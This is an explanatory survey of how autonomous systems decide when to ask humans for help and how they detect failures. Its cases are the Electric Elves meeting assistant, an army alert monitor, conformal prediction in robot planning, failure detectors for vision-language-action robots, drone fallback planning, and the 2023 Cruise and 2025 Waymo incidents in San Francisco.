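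In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, if the user hasn't arrived five minutes before a meeting, Friday asks them what to do. It continues to wait at the starting time, and five minutes later it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority. Each further delay of the same meeting carries a higher penalty, and a fourth is effectively forbidden, so Friday favors one long delay over many short ones.

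The researchers' estimates for two kinds of meeting show why the first version failed.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide immediately | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
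| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the penalty for delay grows exponentially, so their size isn't a literal estimate. The rest of the table is more informative. Asking gains nothing for a large meeting when the user is away, but nearly triples the value for a small meeting when the user is in the office.

Friday doesn't always ask more often when errors do more harm. When the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling, the number of states in which Friday asked first rose and then fell. Friday had less need to ask when the penalty was low, because a mistaken delay did little harm, and also when it was high, because Friday could be confident that it shouldn't delay the meeting.

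Users could also set constraints that overrode the calculation. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to consult them in certain situations. The algorithm first ruled out policies that violated these constraints, then chose the one with the highest expected utility from the rest.

### Six months of use

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. The software chose the speaker in five of the seven auctions for research presentations. People chose the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

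The assistants never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. Their remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members now sent very few emails about late meetings. However, they felt they had less privacy, because the system posted their locations on a web page. Some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) returned to privacy and social norms in a later article on what went wrong with the project.

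This is good evidence that planned handovers prevented the worst failures, but weaker evidence that the assistants generally chose well. Several of the users had built the system, and Scerri and colleagues don't report how many of the delays were unnecessary. A related system for travellers had more trouble outside the university. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) acknowledge in *Beyond the elves* that things didn't go as planned when DARPA, the US defence research agency that had funded the project, began using it.

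The model also showed that auctions did not need such elaborate planning. They followed much the same pattern each time, so the software could use one strategy for all of them, leaving the choice to the human team leader for a while and then deciding itself. Three lines of code replaced the decision process for auctions and, in a test on past records, closed them at nearly the same times.

### What to tell a supervisor

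Friday had one user and a handful of questions, whereas the supervisor of a large team receives thousands of reports, only a few of which deserve attention. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2003), David Wilkins, Thomas Lee and Pauline Berry describe software that compares such reports with the team's plan and alerts the supervisor. They built one version for army operations involving hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and another for small teams of robots. They distinguish eight kinds of alert.

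| Kind of alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Departure from the plan | A unit is late or out of position |
| Broken standing rule | A robot's battery is running low |
| New opportunity | An unexpected target appears |
| Adversarial activity | Hostile vehicles are using a monitored route |
| Predicted problem | A robot is falling further and further behind schedule |
| Contingency plan | The conditions for a prepared alternative now hold |
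| System problem | Data from the sensors has stopped arriving |
| Information the user has asked for | A robot sees a fire on its way to another task |

Whether something counts as a departure depends on the task. If ten soldiers have to observe a valley, one reaching the observation point may be enough, but an attack may need all ten.

Wilkins, Lee and Berry distinguish the value of information from the *value of an alert*, which also accounts for the interruption. Suppose a report has a 10% chance of changing a commander's decision, and the change would improve the outcome by 20 points. The report is worth 2 points. The software should pass it on if the interruption would do 1 point of harm, but not if the commander is dealing with something urgent and the interruption would do 5. An alert can also be valuable when its information is old, because the commander may have forgotten a fact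 that matters for the next decision.

The researchers didn't think anyone could supply such numbers for a battle, so their software used adjustable rules to assign each alert one of four priorities or suppress it:

- A unit had to be 150 metres out of position or 30 seconds late before the software raised an alert. Tasks that needed close coordination could have stricter limits.
- After an alert about an enemy, the software held back similar alerts about the same enemy for 90 seconds. For friendly units, the interval was 120 seconds.
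- It repeated a warning about a threat only if the threat had become significantly stronger or closer.
- After 12 minutes, it assumed that the user might have forgotten an alert, and no longer counted it as a reason to suppress a new one.
- It combined related alerts about several units into one alert about the larger unit they belonged to.

Because searching for a better plan can be as hard as planning itself, the design leaves opportunities to the user's judgement. The user may also have information that the software lacks, such as how the international media would report an operation. But none of the 13 specific types of alert in the army version was for opportunities, so its evaluation didn't test this approach.

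That evaluation used a detailed simulation of a 90-minute battle, which sent more than 45,000 events to the software. The battalion commander's monitor issued 73 alerts, or about one every 74 seconds. A company commander's monitor issued 36, and a platoon leader's issued 7. The researchers and their military experts judged that the software had reported every important situation and that fewer than 10% of the alerts were unwanted. None of the unwanted alerts had the highest priority. For comparison, the researchers cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false.

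These results are encouraging, but some of the judges had helped develop the software, and the evaluation did not measure whether the alerts improved commanders' decisions. The researchers had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts a commander could tolerate, so an alert every 74 seconds could still be too many for someone running a battle.

Adapting the software to robots took about one person-week. In tests, two real robots pursued two others. When a robot lost sight of its target, the software had to notify it immediately so that it could start searching, but telling the human supervisor at once would have been unhelpful. The software therefore gave the robot time to find the target again before alerting the supervisor.

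### What the models assume about people

Electric Elves treated a user who hadn't answered yet as just as likely to answer in the next minute as in the first. But silence often means the user is away. In the earlier example, suppose the user is equally likely to be at their desk, answering at a rate of 0.2 per minute, or away and unable to answer. The average rate at the start is still 0.1 per minute. After seven silent minutes, however, the chance that the user is at their desk has fallen to about 20%. The software should then take over soon afterwards instead of waiting 20 minutes. Friday avoided part of this problem by tracking where its user was.

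The system also treated each decision separately, although Scerri and colleagues recognised that a user with many questions would respond to each one more slowly. If five questions cut the response rate for each from 0.1 to 0.02 per minute, the software should take over after 4 minutes. Remote staff who help driverless taxis face the same problem when requests queue up. The army monitor allowed for limited attention only by tracking the alerts it had already given and letting users adjust its settings. It had no way to detect whether the commander had read an alert or was busy with something else.

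Friday treated every answer from its user as correct. This is reasonable when the question is whether the user will attend a meeting, but supervisors of larger teams can be wrong about the conditions their team faces. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, report that human advice sometimes made teams of software agents perform worse in simulated disaster responses. The human may have a better overview but lack accurate, up-to-date information about each agent's surroundings. *RIAACT* concludes that a team should neither accept nor reject human input blindly. In the formula for waiting, bad advice makes q_U − q_A negative, so the software loses by asking even if the user answers immediately.

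People can also decide when to consult the software. Ramchurn, Jiang and colleagues studied disaster response teams that could request plans from a software agent. These teams completed more tasks and worked more efficiently than teams that divided the work only by talking among themselves. But the researchers warn that letting teams request plans without limit could lead to poor performance.

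## Robots run by neural networks: detecting failure and asking for help

Friday's designers could list its possible actions and the situations each would lead to. Many newer robots have no such list. In these robots, a neural network called a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and produces a short series of arm movements, or *action chunk*. It then takes new images and produces the next chunk. The network learned this from demonstrations. Nobody has written down what must be true before the gripper closes or what should be true afterwards, so a monitor like PLANEX has no conditions to check.

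Some robots still have written preconditions and effects. For example, in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, Yuan and Holladay (2026) programmed such a robot to test whether a pen has ink by drawing with it. But VLAs also attempt tasks that nobody has modelled, and often fail. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed at familiar tasks in 80–90% of attempts, but at new tasks in only 30–60%.

### Asking when several steps are plausible

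An earlier kind of learned robot still has a plan in words. A language model chooses the next step, for example "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and separate software moves the arm. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo for deciding when such a robot should ask a person:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, which stands for any step not listed.
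2. The model has to choose one letter. The program records the probability that the model gives to each.
3. The program discards every option whose probability is below a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The letters matter because a language model tends to give a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, even if the long sentence describes the better step.

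A designer could simply set the cut-off at 30%, but language models are often confident when they are wrong, so nobody would know how often this discards the right step. *Conformal prediction* sets the cut-off from past cases instead. Suppose the designer has 99 cases with known answers and wants to lose the right step in at most 10% of new cases. For each past case, the program calculates

score = 1 − probability that the model gave to the right step

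A high score means that the model gave the right step a low probability. The program sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. In general, with N cases and an error limit of ε, it takes the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here N is 99 and ε is 0.1, so the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks which bowl to use. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

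The method works because the new case's score, if the case comes from the same source as the 99 past ones, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the method keeps the right step.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives correct steps low probabilities, which lowers the cut-off. More wrong options then pass it, so the robot asks for help more often. With Google's PaLM 2, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of kitchen tasks. With GPT-3.5, it needed help in 86% to reach about the same rate of correct choices.

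Long tasks need a stricter cut-off because small risks of error add up over many steps. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. They represent each past task by the correct step to which the model gave the lowest probability, because if that step passes the cut-off, all the other correct steps do too.

The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. One picked up objects in an office kitchen and put them in a drawer or a bin, following ambiguous instructions, with a target of choosing correctly in 85% of tasks. The other sorted toy food according to preferences it knew only in part, with a target of 75%. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method that kept the most probable options until their probabilities added up to a chosen total. They adjusted this total so that both methods would choose correctly equally often.

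| Robot | Method | Correct choices | Tasks completed | Tasks in which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Robots clearly do better when they can ask for help, but answering them takes a lot of human attention. The kitchen robot made about 27 requests for every ten extra tasks it completed. The sorting robot asked at least once in almost every task, so someone had to stay nearby.

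The robots completed fewer tasks than they chose correctly because an arm can drop the right object. The guarantee covers only the choice of step, and it depends on several conditions:

- New cases must come from the same source as the past ones. Calibration in an office kitchen guarantees nothing in a hospital.
- The description of the scene must be right. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, the language model can't take it into account.
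- The person must answer, and answer correctly. KnowNo has no rule for what to do if nobody replies, the problem that led Friday's designers to plan several handovers.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is only an average. If one instruction in five is ambiguous, a robot can meet a 90% target by getting every clear instruction right and half of the ambiguous ones wrong. Every mistake also counts equally toward the error limit, whether the robot puts an apple in the wrong bin or a metal bowl in the microwave.

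### Watching a robot while it moves

KnowNo makes its decision before each step, but a VLA produces a new action chunk every fraction of a second and has no list of options to compare. Researchers have therefore built detectors that calculate a failure score for each chunk and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They often use conformal prediction to set the threshold from successful runs. If they set it so that 90% of successful runs stay below it from start to finish, about 10% will cause a false alarm. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

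*SAFE* reports that when a robot is failing, the activity inside its VLA tends to fall into the same "failure zone" whatever the task. A small additional network learns to recognise this zone from successful and failed runs, and adds less than a millisecond to each decision. On simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, the network gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing.

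Disagreement between possible actions is another warning sign. A detector can have the VLA produce several action chunks from the same image and measure how much they differ, but producing ten chunks instead of one made two VLAs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. Comparing successive chunks where they overlap is quicker. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this comparison with a check for unusual internal activity, and needs no examples of failure. Measuring disagreement can miss failures when a network is consistently wrong, and can raise false alarms when its actions vary between two equally good ways to pick up a cup.

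A detector can also judge the camera images directly, without relying on the VLA. A *vision-language model*, which processes both images and text, can estimate how far a task has progressed, but its size is a disadvantage. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) compared Robometer, a model of this kind with 4 billion parameters, with a small probe that reads the VLA's internal activity. After extra training on the robot's own runs, Robometer distinguished success from failure about as well as the probe, but the probe needed far less computation.

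*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller image model and adds a prediction. One part of its detector looks for signs of failure in the current image. The other predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed chunk of actions, and checks the predicted scene for the same signs. This learned prediction partly replaces a written list of effects. When the researchers replaced the proposed actions with actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5%, so it did depend on the proposed actions.

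The table compares three detectors on recordings of a real robot. The percentages are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successes in which it raises no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The times include the 67 milliseconds that the VLA takes to produce a chunk.

| Detector | Evidence | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes | Time per check |
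|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Disagreement between sampled actions | 61% | 72% | 55% | 224 ms |
| SAFE | Activity inside the VLA | 69% | 89% | 68% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | Camera images and predicted effects | 71% | 90% | 80% | 81 ms |

ReAP's advantage is large only for the cubes. All three detectors also did much worse on cloth than on plates, so a result on one task is a poor predictor of results on another.

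### How early the warning comes

A detector can give early warnings simply by raising an alarm on every run. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, a detector called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm on average only 16% of the way through failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, hardly better than guessing. In another simulation, a detector called FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through failed runs. ReAP was slightly less accurate in that simulation, at 77%, but its average alarm came 33% of the way through. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

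An alarm a third of the way through a run may be too late if the robot has already dropped the object. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a vision-language model to label the moment of failure in recorded runs, and counted only alarms raised no later than that moment. They also trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on what happened before each failure, reasoning that a detector trained on the aftermath learns to recognise a dropped bowl rather than one about to fall.

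Each detector's score is the share of failures it catches in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%.

| Tests | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with new tasks that need a new skill | 67.8% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% |

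Training on the period before failure seems to help with new skills in simulation. On the real robot, though, neither detector was much better than random alarms when the task was new, which is when a VLA is most likely to fail.

New tasks also undermine the guarantees. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG to limit both false alarms and missed failures. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated tests, depending on the target, the procedure found no threshold that could meet both limits, which is useful to know before using the robot. When it found one, both limits always held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of these tests. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm limit on new tasks in at most 21% of tests. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust by training and calibrating them on deliberately altered scenes.

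As a robot improves and fails less often, a smaller share of its failure detector's alarms will be correct. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate a minimum for this share from the two limits. In their tests, it was between 58% and 71%.

### When there is no time to think

A detector that recognises an unusual scene may not tell whether the scene is dangerous. A large language model can often work this out, but it may take seconds. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, measured the delays on a delivery drone. A small onboard language model took 0.028 seconds to convert a description of the scene into numbers for comparison. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds to reason over the internet, and GPT-4 took 18.9. At 2.5 metres per second, roughly the drone's speed in simulation, it would travel 7 centimetres,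 8 metres and 47 metres during these delays.

Newer detectors span a similar range of speeds, though they don't all do the same job. *Foresight* (2026) predicts the consequences of a robot's actions with a model that takes 183 milliseconds per check, even on a powerful data-centre processor, while a SAFE detector takes about 0.1 milliseconds. Slow hardware adds to the delay. One widely used VLA takes 221 milliseconds to produce an action chunk on a consumer graphics card. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) found that such delays are especially risky when the camera's view has also changed, so testing the two problems separately will miss the worst cases.

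A monitor can detect a danger quickly and correctly but still be too late to prevent it. In an example from *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a robot watering a plant spilled water on a radio. A fast monitor detected the danger and sent a stop command at 2.33 seconds, before the water landed at 2.60 seconds, but the rest of the system took another 1.56 seconds to stop the robot. A slower model running alongside took 7.11 seconds and wrongly classified the scene as safe.

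### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

AESOP, a system by Sinha and colleagues, uses a fast detector to trigger the slow model when it is needed, and a controller to keep the drone safe while the model runs.

The fast detector stores descriptions of scenes in which the drone has flown safely, each converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each new scene in the same way and finds the most similar stored ones. If the match is worse than for 95% of normal scenes, it raises an alarm. This method recognised anomalies in written test scenes better than GPT-4 did when its stored scenes covered enough of what the robot normally encounters.

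An anomaly, such as an unfamiliar football on the ground, may be harmless, so an alarm only starts the slow reasoner. This large language model decides whether the drone should continue or use one of its fallbacks, for example landing in a field or a car park.

The drone keeps moving in the meantime, and by the time the answer arrives, it may have flown too far to reach the field. The controller therefore plans a path to each fallback and requires all these paths to begin with the same movements:

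first K steps towards the field = first K steps towards the car park

K is the longest time the reasoner could take. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part and at its end can still reach whichever fallback the reasoner chooses. In practice, the drone slows down and descends. If the reasoner decides there is no danger, the drone resumes its delivery.

Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two other controllers in 500 simulated scenarios. AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A controller that planned fallback paths but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning a fallback path only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

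The 100% figure shows that the drone could carry out the decision, but not that the decision was right. In written tests about an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and in 10% of harmless ones. The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but step-by-step reasoning took at least twice as long on average. A longer delay requires a longer shared path, which may be compatible with fewer fallbacks. A drone that can hover has much more freedom during this delay than a car on a motorway.

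*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before an alarm is raised. During normal operation, it occasionally has large models identify safe places and anticipate what could go wrong. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot only has to plan a path to one of these places and avoid the areas that now look dangerous. FORTRESS judged safety more accurately than slow models that started reasoning only when the problem arose. But like contingency planning, it depends partly on anticipating the right dangers.

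### What happens after an alarm

Many of these experiments test only detection. Liu and colleagues, for example, recorded ReAP's alarms without letting them affect the robot. The quickest response to an alarm is to go back and retry. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a system that returns a stuck robot to an earlier safe position without diagnosing the cause.

A system needs some idea of what is going wrong to correct a robot's next action, so VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp. In one demonstration, it predicted that a gripper was about to miss a mushroom. The system paused the VLA, moved the arm towards the mushroom and resumed the VLA, and the robot picked up the mushroom. Podolinsky and colleagues present only examples of such corrections, not how often they work.

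In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) returned simulated robots to saved moments and tried different actions from there to measure what a response can achieve. They ran 128,340 of these continuations with two VLAs. They counted a moment as recoverable if they estimated that the robot still had at least a 50% chance of finishing the task in time.

With one VLA, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which the robot could have recovered by carrying on. This rose to 34 with a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, put down anything it seemed to be holding, drew back its arm and let the VLA try again. The script did not help the other VLA overall, and it made fewer runs recoverable with deliberately weakened versions of the first. Interrupting a run can spoil an attempt that the VLA would have corrected on its own.

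The alarms also tended to come late. For the first VLA, failures typically became unrecoverable after step 64 of 220, even with the script available. A monitor that looked for a lack of progress caught 88% of failures, but on average not until step 133.

A late alarm can still save time by ending a hopeless attempt, but a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that resetting the scene takes as long as ten typical successful runs. For the first VLA, about 14 runs in 100 fail. A perfect detector would stop each failing run immediately, saving the time of 0.23 resets per failure, or about 3.1 resets in total. Each false alarm loses the time of about 1.24 resets, because someone has to reset the scene and the robot has to start again. Two or three false alarms in the 86 successful runs, a rate of about 3%, would therefore cancel the savings.

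The real monitor stopped failures so late that it could save time only if its false-alarm rate was at most 1%, but the actual rate was 7%. None of the monitors tested with the two strong VLAs was shown to be better than never intervening. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset made the losses 3 to 13 times smaller but didn't produce a clear gain. One detector saved time with a weakened VLA that failed in 34% of runs, because there were more failures to catch and fewer successes to interrupt.

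These calculations count only time and resets, and the simulated robots failed only by running out of time. If a failure could break equipment or injure someone, preventing it would matter much more, and more false alarms would be acceptable. They would also be more tolerable if the robot's first response did little harm, as when Sinha and colleagues' drone slows down while the language model assesses the scene.

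## Driverless taxis: a wrong diagnosis in 2023 and too many requests in 2025

When something goes wrong, a driverless taxi usually stops or pulls over. The industry calls this fallback a *minimal risk condition*. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term requires only a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, so the remaining risk can still be high. This fallback has twice caused serious trouble in San Francisco. In October 2023, a taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. In December 2025, another company's taxis blocked streets during a power cut while they waited for remote staff to respond to their requests.

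### The collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2021. After the collision, it hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Cruise filed a redacted copy of Exponent's report (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services.

At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car with no passengers and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. The table combines Exponent's timings with Koopman's account of when the remote staff connected.

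| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
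| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres from its first stop |

The software chose its response to a collision partly from the type of object and the point of impact. It treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person, so its failure to recognise the pedestrian did not change its response, but its mistake about where it had hit her did. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact. It ranked side impacts as less severe and responded to them by stopping in the outermost lane, away from traffic.

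The software worked out the point of impact from the object's last position according to its sensors. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. They detected only one raised leg, which stuck out towards the neighbouring lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

Even then, the car didn't need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the position as a place to stop.

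### A sensible fallback with an unchecked precondition

Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a car standing in traffic may cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car. Cruise's software could not reliably check this precondition and relied on its diagnosis of the collision.

As Fritz advises on diagnosis, a system needn't tell two explanations apart if the same response is right under both. Staying still was close to being such a response. It was the right response to a frontal impact with a person, and after a side impact it would only have blocked a lane for a while.

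The car also had evidence against its diagnosis. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't identify or track them. A monitor for mechanical faults stopped the car because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. This monitor could trigger a stop without identifying the cause of the mismatch. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

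Koopman argues that the car should have waited for permission from remote staff before moving again. The rule for valuing a check supports this. Suppose blocking a lane for half a minute does 1 unit of harm and dragging a person does 10,000. Waiting for someone to look is worthwhile if the chance that a person is under the car is above 1 in 10,000. Cruise's software already treated the object it had hit as a person, so the chance was surely higher than that. Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars so quick to move because earlier breakdowns had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism.

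It is less clear whether the car should have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. But it calculates that the car would have stopped in time if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. Koopman gives more weight to this calculation and to an earlier missed warning. The paths the software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian crossed, but it checked only whether either would get in the car's way, not whether they would hit each other.

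### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the software in 950 cars. Cruise updated the part that detects collisions and selects the car's response, and states that an updated car would have remained stationary after hitting the pedestrian. The report doesn't explain how the new software selects a response.

Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about 5 million miles in total, but by February 2026 Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. In a fleet of that size, a fault with the same collision rate would cause one such collision about every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

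Information also failed to reach the right people after the car stopped. According to notes from an internal interview, one remote worker could "see and hear the bumps" as the car ran over the pedestrian. Yet Cruise at first classed the accident as minor, and news of the dragging didn't begin to spread through the company until more than six hours later, when an engineer posted about it in the online channel set up for the accident. Over 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time staff briefed regulators that day, but the staff didn't mention it and relied on a video that poor internet connections interrupted.

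The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) reports that Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, also has remote staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer questions from the software when it is unsure about something, and it can accept or reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a special team in the United States that deals with crashes and other safety incidents could move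 a stopped car.

Half of the staff work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and the American centres, and 0.25 seconds between a car and the centres in the Philippines.

Remote staff can also give a car wrong information. Seven companies answered questions about their remote staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. None of the companies would disclose how often their cars need help.

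When traffic lights lose power, Waymo's cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes the software also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these checks as a precaution that dates from the early days of the service and had worked during smaller power cuts.

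### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC an account of what followed. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble at dark signals. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

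The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the CPUC's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the problem at dark signals. But the total also doesn't show how serious some stops were, since a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. Waymo gives no figures for the response times, which it describes as "longer than typical".

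The city's evidence comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. They identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In three cases, Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department:

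- Firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a car to make room for other crews.
- A stationary car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a street that a crew needed to reach a burning building.

Seven incidents blocked public transport, and one delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes its count is much too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to write reports.

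Waymo's separate hotline for emergency services also had a queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

### Why the requests overwhelmed the staff

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many remote staff were on duty that evening. In February 2026, it had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time, including the special response team, for some 3,000 cars. It also hasn't disclosed how often the cars asked for help, so the rates in this calculation are assumptions.

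Suppose all 829 cars are in the area at once, and each needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes. The number of staff needed is

cars × time per request / time between requests = 829 × 30 / 600 ≈ 41

If each car asks every five minutes, the number rises to 83. A staff of 70 could handle the first rate but not the second.

A queue then forms. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer can't reach the next junction and ask again. At one request every five minutes, each member of staff can look after ten cars. Seventy people can therefore look after 700, and the other 129 are waiting at any given moment. The average wait is

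cars × time per request / staff − time between requests = 829 × 30 / 70 − 300 ≈ 55 seconds

The table also covers two worse cases. Cars in other cities may need 20 of the 70 staff, and questions may take twice as long to answer when the streets are jammed.

| Assumed demand from each car | Staff needed | Cars waiting, 70 staff | Average wait, 70 staff | Cars waiting, 50 staff | Average wait, 50 staff |
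|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds every 10 minutes | 41 | 0 | None | 0 | None |
| 30 seconds every 5 minutes | 83 | 129 | 0.9 minutes | 329 | 3.3 minutes |
| 60 seconds every 5 minutes | 166 | 479 | 6.8 minutes | 579 | 11.6 minutes |

(With irregular requests, a few cars would wait even in the first row.) A modest rise in demand or drop in staffing can thus leave hundreds of cars stopped in the street where there was almost no delay before.

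Judging by Waymo's own figures, these rates are probably too high for the day as a whole. If the cars had asked for 30 seconds of help at each of 7,000 dark signals, and the requests had been spread evenly over 11 hours, they would have kept only about five people busy. So the requests must have come in a sharp peak or taken much longer than 30 seconds, unless very few staff were free to deal with San Francisco.

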